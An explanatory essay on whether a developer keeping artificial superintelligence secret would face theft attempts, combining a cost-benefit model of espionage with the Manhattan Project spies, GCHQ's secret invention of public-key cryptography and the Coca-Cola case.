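# Would a Developer Who Keeps Artificial Superintelligence Secret Inevitably Face Theft Attempts from Rivals?

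## What can be kept secret, what can be stolen, and when stealing pays

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has announced one, though several companies say they are working towards it. The developer is the company, laboratory or state project that builds an ASI, and it would have to choose between publishing the system, selling access to it and keeping it secret. A rival is a competing company or state that would gain from having the same AI, or lose from not having it. The developer's lead is how far ahead it is of its nearest rival, in time or in capability. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals, including their militaries.

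Rivals may not inevitably try to steal a secret superintelligence, although many people think they would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that once China's government understood what advanced AI was worth, it would spend billions of dollars and assign thousands of people to infiltrating American laboratories. But he thought Beijing had not yet understood this. He also pointed out that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole edge in an hour's conversation. To judge whether theft attempts are inevitable, we first need to know what rivals could steal.

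### What a thief could take

Most of what a trained AI system can do lies in its model weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that the files storing the largest models' weights reach terabytes. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only the file, enough computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Making the file is the expensive part. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent for about 750 words of output. An ASI might cost far more to run, and a rival that wanted many copies would need enough data centres to run them, but the rival would still have skipped the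 research and the training.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that they are harder to guard than weights because the same method may be in code, a planning document, chat messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it. Some methods can be described very briefly. Participants in the study's workshop thought an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Such ideas are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that pace, a rival who obtained two years of unpublished progress could reach the same performance with an eighth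 of the computing power.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train models. Such a thief can apply the method to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made every model they trained afterwards more usable.

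Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to write down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. It is therefore hard to steal, and a rival acquires it mainly by hiring the people who have it.

Finally, a rival can copy part of a model's ability without taking its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. This requires a large supply of answers, so a developer can prevent it by letting no outsider use the model. A developer that sells access cannot fully prevent it.

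### Existence, capability and method

A developer can keep three things secret, separately or together: that a system exists, how capable it is, and how its engineers made it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. The public could use GPT-4 and judge its abilities, so only the method stayed hidden. A developer might also admit to having a new system but understate what it can do. The United States tried to keep all three secret with the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

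A developer can hide a system's existence only if everyone who works near it stays silent. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people had access to the leading laboratories' most important secrets, and complained that they talked about them at parties. A system's capabilities are hard to conceal once outsiders can use it. Some methods are easier to hide than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a subtle training trick may leave no outward sign, while outsiders quickly noticed and reproduced the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

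Each kind of secrecy affects a would-be thief differently. A rival who does not know that the system exists, or thinks it mediocre, has little reason to steal it. A rival who knows what the system can do but not how it was built still wants it, and only has more trouble getting it. Most commercial secrecy in AI has hidden only the method, which does nothing to make theft less tempting.

### Attempts, successes and other ways of getting the prize

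A theft attempt is a deliberate effort to obtain weights, algorithmic secrets or restricted capabilities without permission, whether or not it succeeds. The US federal statute on *Economic espionage* also makes it an offence to try to take a trade secret for a foreign government, or to knowingly buy or receive a stolen one.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 cases of attempted espionage against American firms. In 126 of them, the secrets reached someone who could use them. The other 38 attempts failed. In one failed case, David Lee, a technical director at the paint maker Valspar, copied trade secrets onto a thumb drive and meant to take them to a new job as a vice-president at Nippon Paint. The authorities arrested him before he could deliver anything. Lee was an insider, someone with legitimate access who takes or passes on secrets.

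The 77% success rate is a poor guide to a thief's real chances because Kao and Tadepalli could count only the cases that somebody detected and reported. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many successes and failures went unnoticed. The public record of AI theft is also incomplete, especially for failed attempts. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is some evidence that such thefts are rare, but many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learns of the vast majority of the most elaborate state operations they know about.

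A rival also has lawful alternatives to theft. It can buy access to a model, use weights that a developer has released, hire the developer's staff or make the same discovery independently. It can also wait for costs to fall. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the progress that makes an old ability cheaper also lets the biggest spenders reach new ones, so a rival that waits tends to get what the leader had some time ago.

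Unlike theft, sabotaging the developer's project gives a rival no AI, but it does reduce the developer's lead. A rival may therefore turn to sabotage when theft is hopeless, so a developer whose weights are very hard to copy is not necessarily safe from attack.

### When an attempt pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Applied to a rational rival that is indifferent to risk, this gives a simple rule. An attempt pays when

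pV > c + dL

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, c is its cost whatever the outcome, d is the chance that the victim catches the rival, and L is the rival's loss if caught. V is how much more the rival gains from success than from its best alternative, because a rival whose attempt fails can usually still fall back on that alternative.

If V is $50 billion, c is $1 billion and L is zero, the attempt pays when p is greater than 1/50, or 2%. These figures are invented, but the cost is not obviously too low. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea's entire investment in cyber operations is between $400 million and $800 million. It also notes that a state that already has hacking tools and staff can run one more operation for much less than the full cost of building them.

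The break-even p is higher if the rival expects punishment. With a 50% chance of detection and a loss of $10 billion if caught, dL is $5 billion and the break-even p rises to 12%. A loss of $40 billion raises it to 42%, and at $98 billion the rival would need certain success just to break even. In practice L depends heavily on who the thief is. An individual convicted under the American espionage statute faces up to 15 years in prison. An intelligence officer working from their own country has little to fear from an American court, so for a state L consists mostly of what the victim's government might do in return. The rule also treats a small chance of a large loss as equal to a large chance of a small one if the expected loss is the same. Becker showed that this holds only for someone indifferent to risk. A thief who enjoys risk minds the chance of conviction more than the size of the penalty,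 while the opposite is true of a cautious thief.

V is harder to estimate, and the victim's loss is a poor substitute for it. Kao and Tadepalli found that revenue at firms that lost secrets fell by about 40% within five years relative to other firms in the same industry, but did not fall at firms where the attempted theft failed. They found no sign that China, the beneficiary in most of their cases, gained a larger share of world exports in the affected sectors. Their trade estimates are less certain than their estimates for firms, and they had too little data to measure what individual thieves earned. Still, a theft seems able to harm the victim greatly without benefiting the thief as much.

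For a state that expects ASI to bring a decisive advantage, V includes avoiding being at the mercy of whoever has it, for which a sum of money is only a stand-in. This is why Aschenbrenner expects attempts almost regardless of cost. He quotes an unnamed security expert's estimate that, if stealing the weights were China's top priority, only something like a government project could reduce its chance of success to single-digit percentages. Under the figures above, a 5% chance would still be more than enough to justify an attempt. At those odds, better security would deter the attempt only if it also raised c + dL above $2.5 billion.

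The size of the prize also affects the developer's behaviour. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) presents a formal model in which one firm experiments and another spies on it. A larger reward makes the first firm experiment for longer, which makes a breakthrough more likely and gives the second firm more reason to spy. But if the first firm expects more spying, experimenting is less worthwhile, and this effect can be strong enough that a larger reward leads to less innovation.

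### How secrecy changes the prize

Secrecy alters V in two opposite ways. It hides the prize, and it also takes away the lawful means of getting at it. To separate the two effects, let W be the value of having the ASI, A the value of the rival's best lawful alternative, and q the probability, in the rival's judgement, that the ASI exists. Then, roughly,

V = q(W − A)

and p is the chance of success if there is something to steal. The table keeps W at $50 billion, c at $1 billion and L at zero.

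| Situation | q | A | V | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sells good access to the ASI | 100% | $45 billion | $5 billion | 20% |
| Secret, and the rival barely suspects it | 10% | 0 | $5 billion | 20% |
| Secret, but rumours are circulating | 50% | 0 | $25 billion | 4% |
| Secret, and the rival is sure of it | 100% | 0 | $50 billion | 2% |

With these numbers, near-perfect secrecy discourages theft about as well as selling access does. Imperfect secrecy is much worse than either, because the rival believes the system exists and can get it only by stealing it. The result depends on how good the access for sale is. If the developer sold only a weakened version, worth $10 billion to the rival, V would be $40 billion and selling access would discourage very little theft. Selling access also lets outsiders try to distil the system, which may raise p for that kind of copying.

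### Many rivals, many years

The rule gives an answer for one rival whose figures are known. A developer does not know its rivals' figures and can at best put a probability on each of them trying. Suppose that there are five rivals and that each has a 10% chance of making an attempt in a given year. Over three years that makes fifteen occasions on which an attempt might occur. The chance that none does is 0.9^15, about 21%, so the chance of at least one attempt is

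1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79%

With a single rival it would be 27%. With five rivals and ten years it would be over 99%.

These numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that the fifteen occasions are independent, which they probably would not be. A single leak could alert all five rivals in the same month, and a crisis between governments could change several rivals' decisions at once. If the five always acted in unison, the chance over three years would drop back to 27%. The yearly chance could also change, since a rival that builds its own ASI no longer has much reason to steal one. On the other hand, five rivals may be too few. Many of the thieves in Kao and Tadepalli's cases meant to start their own company or supply a small firm, and a developer would probably not have counted them as rivals beforehand.

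The combined probability never reaches 100%, so an attempt is not strictly inevitable, but the arithmetic shows how quickly modest individual chances add up to a probable attempt. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, about 35 attempts would give an even chance that at least one succeeded.

### When no attempt would occur

The rule also shows what would have to be true for rivals to leave a secret ASI alone. There are six main possibilities:

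- Ignorance. The rivals do not know that the system exists, or they badly underrate it.
- Too little time. The secret loses its value, or the developer gains a decisive advantage, before a rival can organise a theft and make use of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some algorithmic secrets confer an advantage for only a few weeks.
- Inability to use the prize. A rival without chips or engineers gains little from a training method. This is a weak safeguard, since it could sell the method to someone better equipped.
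- A cheaper alternative, such as buying access, hiring or waiting.
- Deterrence. The rival expects a loss so large, or so likely, that dL outweighs the gain.
- Agreement. The rivals accept some arrangement, perhaps a share in the benefits, that is worth more to them than a risky theft.

At least one of these must hold for each rival for as long as the secret is worth taking. They are also hard to combine, because a government cannot easily threaten retaliation for the theft of something whose existence it denies, or negotiate over how to share it. A developer that relies on its rivals' ignorance therefore gives up much of the benefit of deterrence and agreement, and has little other protection if a rival finds out.

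## The Manhattan Project: a secret that its silence helped to reveal

The United States relied on its rivals' ignorance when it built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to hide it from Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union (then an ally), and American politicians who might have cut off its funding. He largely succeeded with the Germans and the politicians. But Soviet agents were inside the project by 1943, and in August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union exploded a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

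### How Moscow found out

Soviet physicists could tell from published research, without the help of spies, that a bomb might be possible. Early in 1941, V. A. Maslov's *Letter to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* drew on research published mostly abroad to urge the military use of atomic energy. At about the same time, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain, as David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

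American physicists had by then begun to hold back their results. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium in California in December 1940 and wrote to the *Physical Review* about it, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021). Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, could no longer find the articles on uranium that used to appear regularly in foreign journals. He had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and nobody was citing even that, as Wellerstein (2013) notes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* Flerov concluded that foreign governments had made the subject secret because they were trying to build a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he sent a series of letters about this to scientists and officials, and one to Stalin, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov,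 Georgii Nikolaevich*.

His inference worked because fission had been such a busy and open field. Withholding the papers protected the method, but a careful reader could tell from their absence that a project existed.

Moscow had received a warning before Flerov's letter to Stalin. In October 1941, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, supplied it with a copy of the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists judged that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb and that Britain could have one in two or three years. Soviet leaders did nothing with the report. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. One intelligence officer, quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), recalled that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into wasting huge resources on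 work with no future.

Historians disagree about how much Flerov's letter contributed. The article *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* credits it with changing Stalin's mind. Holloway, whose account is better documented, gives more weight to separate information about German work on a bomb, which reached Stalin before he approved a small research project in September 1942. Perhaps the letter mattered mainly as confirmation, since Flerov had no connection with the agents Beria distrusted.

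Even then the Soviet leaders only half believed in the bomb. In May 1945, two months before the American test, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the project, asked for just 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin made the bomb his government's first priority only after Hiroshima, years after the spies had started work. Copying documents costs so much less than building a bomb that a government may find it worthwhile even if it suspects the documents are false.

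### How the spies got in

The Manhattan Project was harder to penetrate than its famous spies suggest. Both the agency later called the KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, were spying on it, but for several years the KGB made almost no progress in the United States. The Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017) lists the KGB's failures. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, rebuffed every approach. One of his former students, Joseph Weinberg, took notes on his work to a Communist Party organiser whose house the FBI had bugged, and lost his place on the project. The physicist Boris Podolsky offered a memorandum on enriching uranium, but he wanted a scientific post in Russia and had no interest in joining the Manhattan Project, so nothing came of it. The GRU did recruit a chemist, Clarence Hiskey, but after the FBI saw him with a GRU officer,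 the army called him up and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war.

The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project as part of a British delegation of scientists. He was a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, joined the British bomb programme as a theoretical physicist and offered his help to Soviet intelligence. In the United States, he worked first in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and from 1944 on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. Groves could screen his own recruits strictly, but sharing the work with Britain exposed the project to any mistakes in British screening.

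Theodore Hall volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. He had graduated from Harvard at 18 and learned the project's purpose only when he reached Los Alamos. In the autumn of 1944, aged 19 and on leave, he tried to contact Soviet intelligence and had some trouble doing so. David Greenglass was a machinist whom the army happened to send to Los Alamos. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran an industrial spy ring, recruited him through Greenglass's wife. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian side of the project, passed on data about the Chalk River reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs.

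Most of the spies acted from ideology. Fuchs had risked his life as a communist student in Germany, and he said he later accepted Soviet money only to prove his loyalty. Hall was also a communist, and in old age he said he had wanted to prevent an American nuclear monopoly. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, suspects that Hall's ego at 19 mattered as much. He thinks that Harry Gold, the courier who collected papers from Fuchs and Greenglass, mainly wanted approval. Money was a weak motive because few people would risk decades in prison or death for pay.

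Soviet recruiters had an advantage that a modern rival may lack, because communism then attracted educated people all over the world. Someone who stole AI secrets today might be motivated by nationalism or a belief that software should be free to all. Money might also be a stronger motive at a private company, where a thief risks a much lighter sentence than an atomic spy did.

Groves's security force listened to telephone calls and read mail, but as Wellerstein points out, it caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. Army counterintelligence and the FBI also got in each other's way. Their agents once collided at the door of a restaurant while following the same scientist to lunch with a Soviet diplomat. Haynes adds that both services ranked the Soviet Union fourth among their targets, behind Germany, Japan and Italy.

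The spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees, and historians can't be sure they have identified them all. They named a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, as The Moscow Times reported in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*. The GRU has released very little about its operations, and decoded Soviet cables contain cover names that no one has matched to a person. If a theft from such a heavily studied project could stay hidden for seventy years, thefts of AI model weights could too.

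### What they took, and why one source was not enough

The spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most valuable part was the design of the plutonium bomb. A uranium bomb can use a simple gun that fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. This does not work with plutonium because it undergoes too much spontaneous fission, so the chain reaction would begin before the pieces had fully met and blow them apart. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to detonate. Soviet physicists had no plutonium samples to measure, and according to Holloway, they did not know about the problem of spontaneous fission in plutonium until Fuchs described it.

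Fuchs and Hall also reported on ways of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Russell McNutt, an engineer Rosenberg had recruited, supplied plans of the separation plant at Oak Ridge. The Americans had tried several methods at great expense, and the Soviet Union learned which worked. Haynes considers this the main benefit of the spying. Soviet physicists already understood the theory, but they could now avoid repeating many of the Americans' failed attempts.

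Moscow received the implosion design twice, from Fuchs and from Hall. A second copy was valuable because Beria feared that the FBI was feeding his agents false designs, and because the scientists believed that he might have them shot if the first test failed. Suppose, to invent a figure, that Beria saw a 20% chance that any one agent was passing on fabrications. If the two agents were independent, there was a 64% chance that both were honest, in which case their reports should agree. There was a 4% chance that both were false, in which case the reports would agree only if the FBI had coordinated them. If just one was false, the reports would conflict. Once they matched, the chance of a fabrication was therefore at most

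0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 6%

This depends on the agents being independent, since an FBI that controlled the whole network could have made all the reports agree. Hall at least used a different courier from Fuchs, but the KGB used Gold as a courier for both Fuchs and Greenglass. That link exposed Greenglass in 1950, when Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, and Gold's confession led it to Greenglass and the Rosenbergs.

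Even with two sources, Soviet scientists did not take the design on trust. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he proposed promising lines of research in seminars and let them do the work independently, which earned him a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition.

### How the design undermined the uranium monopoly

The Western allies also tried to keep their lead by controlling the supply of uranium. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust under Groves's control held 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough for a bomb.

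The stolen design made this shortage less serious. Separating enough uranium-235 from the Soviet Union's poor ore for a gun-type bomb would have been slow and expensive. But the ore was adequate for a reactor, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium, and the Soviets now had a proven way to make plutonium explode. They produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, two years after their first test. The trust might have delayed them longer if Groves had also kept the implosion design secret.

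Finding uranium still took the Soviets time and effort. In 1945 Khariton's search party found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The next year they located large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and by 1951 some 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Uranium was less rare than Groves believed. It had few uses before the war, so hardly anyone had looked for it.

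### How much time the theft saved

Estimates of the time saved range from very little to about three years. The National Security Archive puts it at a year or two. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway's research suggests that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two to three years. Haynes gives no figure but thinks the spying made the bomb much quicker and much cheaper to build. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, deny that intelligence officers deserve the credit rather than physicists. Members of each profession have reason to favor their own side's account, but Kurchatov, a physicist, wrote during the war that espionage had let his team bypass many laborious stages.

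Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a reliable number on it, because Soviet scientists repeated so much of the work for themselves. The checking may have used up a good part of the time that the information saved, so that the main gain was confidence. Another difficulty is that a bomb needs both a design and plutonium, so that roughly

date of the test = the later of (design ready, plutonium ready)

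The stolen design saved time only if the Soviets would have taken longer to work out implosion than to produce the plutonium. If the plutonium would have been ready in 1949 anyway, and implosion would have taken them until 1951, the design saved two years. Production certainly caused long delays. Kurchatov's original target was 1947, and faults shut down his first production reactor for a year. But the spies had reported on production too, and nobody knows how much longer it would have taken without them.

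Two years could matter a great deal. Stalin refused several North Korean requests to invade the South before he agreed in 1950. According to Haynes, one of the three reasons Stalin gave for changing his mind was that a Soviet bomb would deter the United States from using its own.

The Americans overestimated their lead. In late 1945, Groves's forecasts of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 20 years, and in September 1948 the CIA thought a Soviet test was most likely in mid-1953. Gordin observes that forecasters with more access to secrets tended to make longer and less accurate predictions. Groves knew that uranium was scarce and Soviet industry was ruined, but he underestimated what Stalin could extract from it by force. He also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project, but apparently left it out of his estimates. A developer that measures its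 lead by how long its own work took can make the same mistake, since a thief does not have to repeat all that work.

### The official history

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the *Smyth Report* (1945), an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth recalled in an article for the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, that President Truman made the final decision to release it. Some officials believed that citizens of a democracy had a right to know about the bomb, and expected the Soviets to learn most of the report's contents anyway. Groves wanted an approved account because tens of thousands of former employees were about to start talking, and it would show them how much they could disclose.

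His critics thought the report gave too much away. It omitted a great deal, and *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how carefully it balanced openness and secrecy. But the report revealed the scale of the effort and indicated which methods were worth trying. The Soviet programme used it as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of engineers who had never worked on anything nuclear. Intelligence from spies could not easily have been used this way, because sharing it with thousands of people would have exposed the spies.

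One of the omissions backfired. The August edition contained a sentence showing that waste products from fission had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, where the Americans made their plutonium. Groves's staff removed it from the edition that Princeton University Press published soon afterwards, but it appeared word for word in the Russian translation. Someone in Moscow had evidently read the report closely, and anyone who compared the two editions would have seen which sentence the Americans regretted publishing. Flerov had similarly learned from the absence of journal articles.

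The wider dispute was about what secrecy could achieve. Many scientists held that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Groves and other generals replied that a rival starting from nothing would still have to rediscover countless industrial tricks, and that making it spend more money and time was worthwhile even if it eventually succeeded. The scientists were right that a permanent monopoly was impossible, but delay is still valuable, and the spies and the *Smyth Report* both shortened it. Secrecy towards an ally also did political harm. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever Truman told him, but that franker talk before Hiroshima might have left less bitterness. The exposure of Nunn May in 1946 cannot have helped that year's plan for international control.

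### Why Germany did not get in

Germany had excellent physicists, its own uranium project and a more urgent need for a bomb than the Soviet Union had, yet no German agent is known to have penetrated the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein looked for signs that the Germans knew about it and found very few. After the war the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall and secretly recorded their conversations. When the group heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg suggested that some American amateur had been bluffing. The recordings are imperfect evidence, because some of the scientists said little and the group may have suspected the microphones. A few rumours had reached Germany during the war. In 1944 an official asked Heisenberg whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and by one of his own accounts he said no.

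Germany made at least one attempt to steal information about the project. Early in 1945 a German intelligence officer radioed an agent in the United States to ask where the Americans produced heavy water, which some reactors need, and how their laboratories protected workers from radiation. The FBI was running the agent's radio station. By then the Americans had built huge reactors that used graphite instead of heavy water, and Wellerstein takes how basic the questions were as a sign of how little the Germans knew. Germany is therefore better described as a rival that tried and failed, though its attempt was very late and feeble.

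Overconfidence was one cause. German physicists believed they led the world and expected the Allies to want their research, so they had little reason to look for a more advanced project elsewhere. Otto Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American papers on fission had stopped in 1940, but nobody in Germany seems to have drawn Flerov's conclusion in time. German intelligence was also inept. Haynes describes how the FBI took over the radio through which German agents in the United States sent their reports. Germany could not count on sympathisers either, because the Nazis had driven many scientists abroad, and a communist refugee such as Fuchs was eager to help the Nazis' enemies.

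Germany also could have done little with the secrets. Its project employed perhaps 1,000 people, and when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg asked for very little money. So Groves's secrecy worked best against a rival that did not suspect it was behind and was not seriously trying to build a bomb. A developer today could not expect rival AI laboratories to be so complacent, because they constantly compare themselves with one another.

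### How far the comparison with AI goes

After stealing a bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on its programme in one way or another. A thief who copies an AI's weights, by contrast, gets a finished product and can copy it again at almost no cost.

Stolen weights are also easier to check. Kurchatov could not be certain the implosion design worked until the 1949 test, but an engineer with the right computers could run a stolen model and test it on problems the same day. False documents, which Beria feared, would therefore be a weak defence, although a developer might be able to plant a hidden fault that simple tests would miss.

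On the other hand, weights take up much more space than designs. At 3,000 characters a page, 10,000 pages of text are about 30 megabytes, while the weights of the largest models take up terabytes, tens of thousands of times as much. Gold could carry papers away on a train, but a thief of weights has to move a huge file through a network or remove hardware, and a guard could notice either. Algorithmic secrets are more like the atomic ones, since a scientist like Fuchs could memorize the most important of them.

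A shortage of computing power would limit someone who stole an ASI's weights much as the shortage of uranium limited the Soviets, especially if the thief wanted to train a successor. But the Soviet case also shows that relying on scarce materials alone is risky. Implosion let Stalin's scientists use ore that was of little use for a uranium bomb, and a stolen training method could likewise let a rival do more with its chips. Controlling chips and protecting methods therefore reinforce each other.

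A lack of tacit knowledge would also limit the thief. Soviet physicists made good use of the stolen papers because they were already working on the same problems, and a country without such physicists would have gained far less. George Koval, a GRU agent who had worked at Oak Ridge, and Seborer both ended up in the Soviet Union, but official distrust limited how much they could help. A thief who had an ASI's weights would need less tacit knowledge, because the system itself might supply much of the missing expertise.

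Flerov's method of detection would probably work less well now. Leading AI companies already keep most of their methods secret, so one more unpublished idea would hardly stand out. Outsiders would have to look for other signs, such as a company buying far more chips than its products seem to need, or withdrawing its best researchers from public view.

The Soviet Union also had time to catch up. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, and Stalin, who knew from Fuchs how small the stockpile was, judged that so few bombs could not defeat him. A rival that expected a secret ASI to give its owner a decisive advantage within months would not have time for a four-year copying programme. It would have to steal the weights early or consider attacking the project.

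## Valuable secrets with no successful theft: British public-key cryptography and the Coca-Cola documents

Other valuable secrets seem to have escaped theft. In the early 1970s James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson invented public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Most secure communication online now depends on it. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, and nobody has reported a theft. In 2006 a Coca-Cola employee and two accomplices tried to sell confidential company documents to Pepsi. Pepsi warned Coca-Cola, and the thieves dealt with an undercover FBI agent instead.

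### How public-key cryptography works

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which a courier usually carried. Each pair among 1,000 people would need its own key, for a total of 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 keys. In G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), Cocks recalls that handling keys was becoming increasingly expensive as the armed forces issued encryption devices to lower-level units.

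Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* explains the solution with padlocks. Bob leaves copies of his open padlock at post offices and keeps the only key. Anyone can use one to lock a message in a box that only Bob can open. Cocks made a mathematical padlock out of prime numbers. Suppose Bob chooses the primes 5 and 7 and publishes their product, 35. To send him the number 2, Alice raises 2 to the power of 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. Bob can turn 18 back into 2 because he knows the primes. An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 18 would first have to find the primes, which is easy for 35 but gets far harder as the primes get larger.

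### How outsiders found it without stealing it

In the 1960s nearly everyone thought that secret messages required a shared secret. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. The person receiving the call added noise to the line so that an eavesdropper couldn't make out the speaker, then subtracted the noise. In 1970 Ellis proved that the same could be done with written messages, but his proof relied on impossibly large tables of numbers.

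GCHQ took nearly four years to find a practical method. Singh reports that Cocks and Williamson each needed less than an hour once they had heard about the problem. Both were very able, and colleagues had already tried and failed, but they also knew from Ellis's proof that a method was possible.

Researchers outside GCHQ found the same ideas without that assurance. The dates below come from Ellis and from van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*.

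| Idea | At GCHQ | Outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret communication without a key shared in advance | Ellis, January 1970 | Ralph Merkle, autumn 1974; Whitfield Diffie, May 1975 | About 5 years |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line by exchanging powers of a number | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Martin Hellman, May 1976 | At most 2 years 4 months |

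The researchers outside GCHQ had their own reasons to look for public-key cryptography. Merkle, a student at Berkeley, suggested the problem as a course project, dropped the course when his instructor disliked the proposal, and kept working on it. Diffie wanted a way to sign contracts by computer and did not want to trust a central authority with keys. In 1973 the American government had also asked for proposals for a public encryption standard, which made sharing keys a problem for businesses as well as armies. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a profile by the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart.

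GCHQ therefore lost its lead even though none of its documents were taken. It also made less of the invention than the outsiders did. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency never understood what it had, because an army can distribute keys down its chain of command and rarely needs to write to strangers. He goes too far in saying that the British did not see the invention as a way to manage keys, since Ellis and Cocks both give key management as the reason for the work. But he is right that they missed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis revealed almost nothing beyond the remark "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

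By then secrecy was mostly keeping GCHQ from getting the credit. It planned to publish in 1987 but became more cautious after a retired intelligence officer, Peter Wright, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*. Ellis died a month before Cocks finally made the announcement.

A foreign government would have had little reason to look for Britain's public-key method. It probably shared the general belief that such a method was impossible, and the method would mainly have reduced its need for couriers to deliver keys. After 1977, it could read about the method in *Scientific American*.

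### The Soviet spy at GCHQ

The Soviet Union did have a spy at GCHQ at the time, Geoffrey Prime, who worked there from 1968 to 1977 and passed on much of what he knew. Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that officials reviewed his security clearance four times during his years of spying and never doubted him (Hansard, 1983). In 1973 he confessed to his wife, who told a friend. Prime then named the friend as a referee, and she assured the investigator that he was trustworthy.

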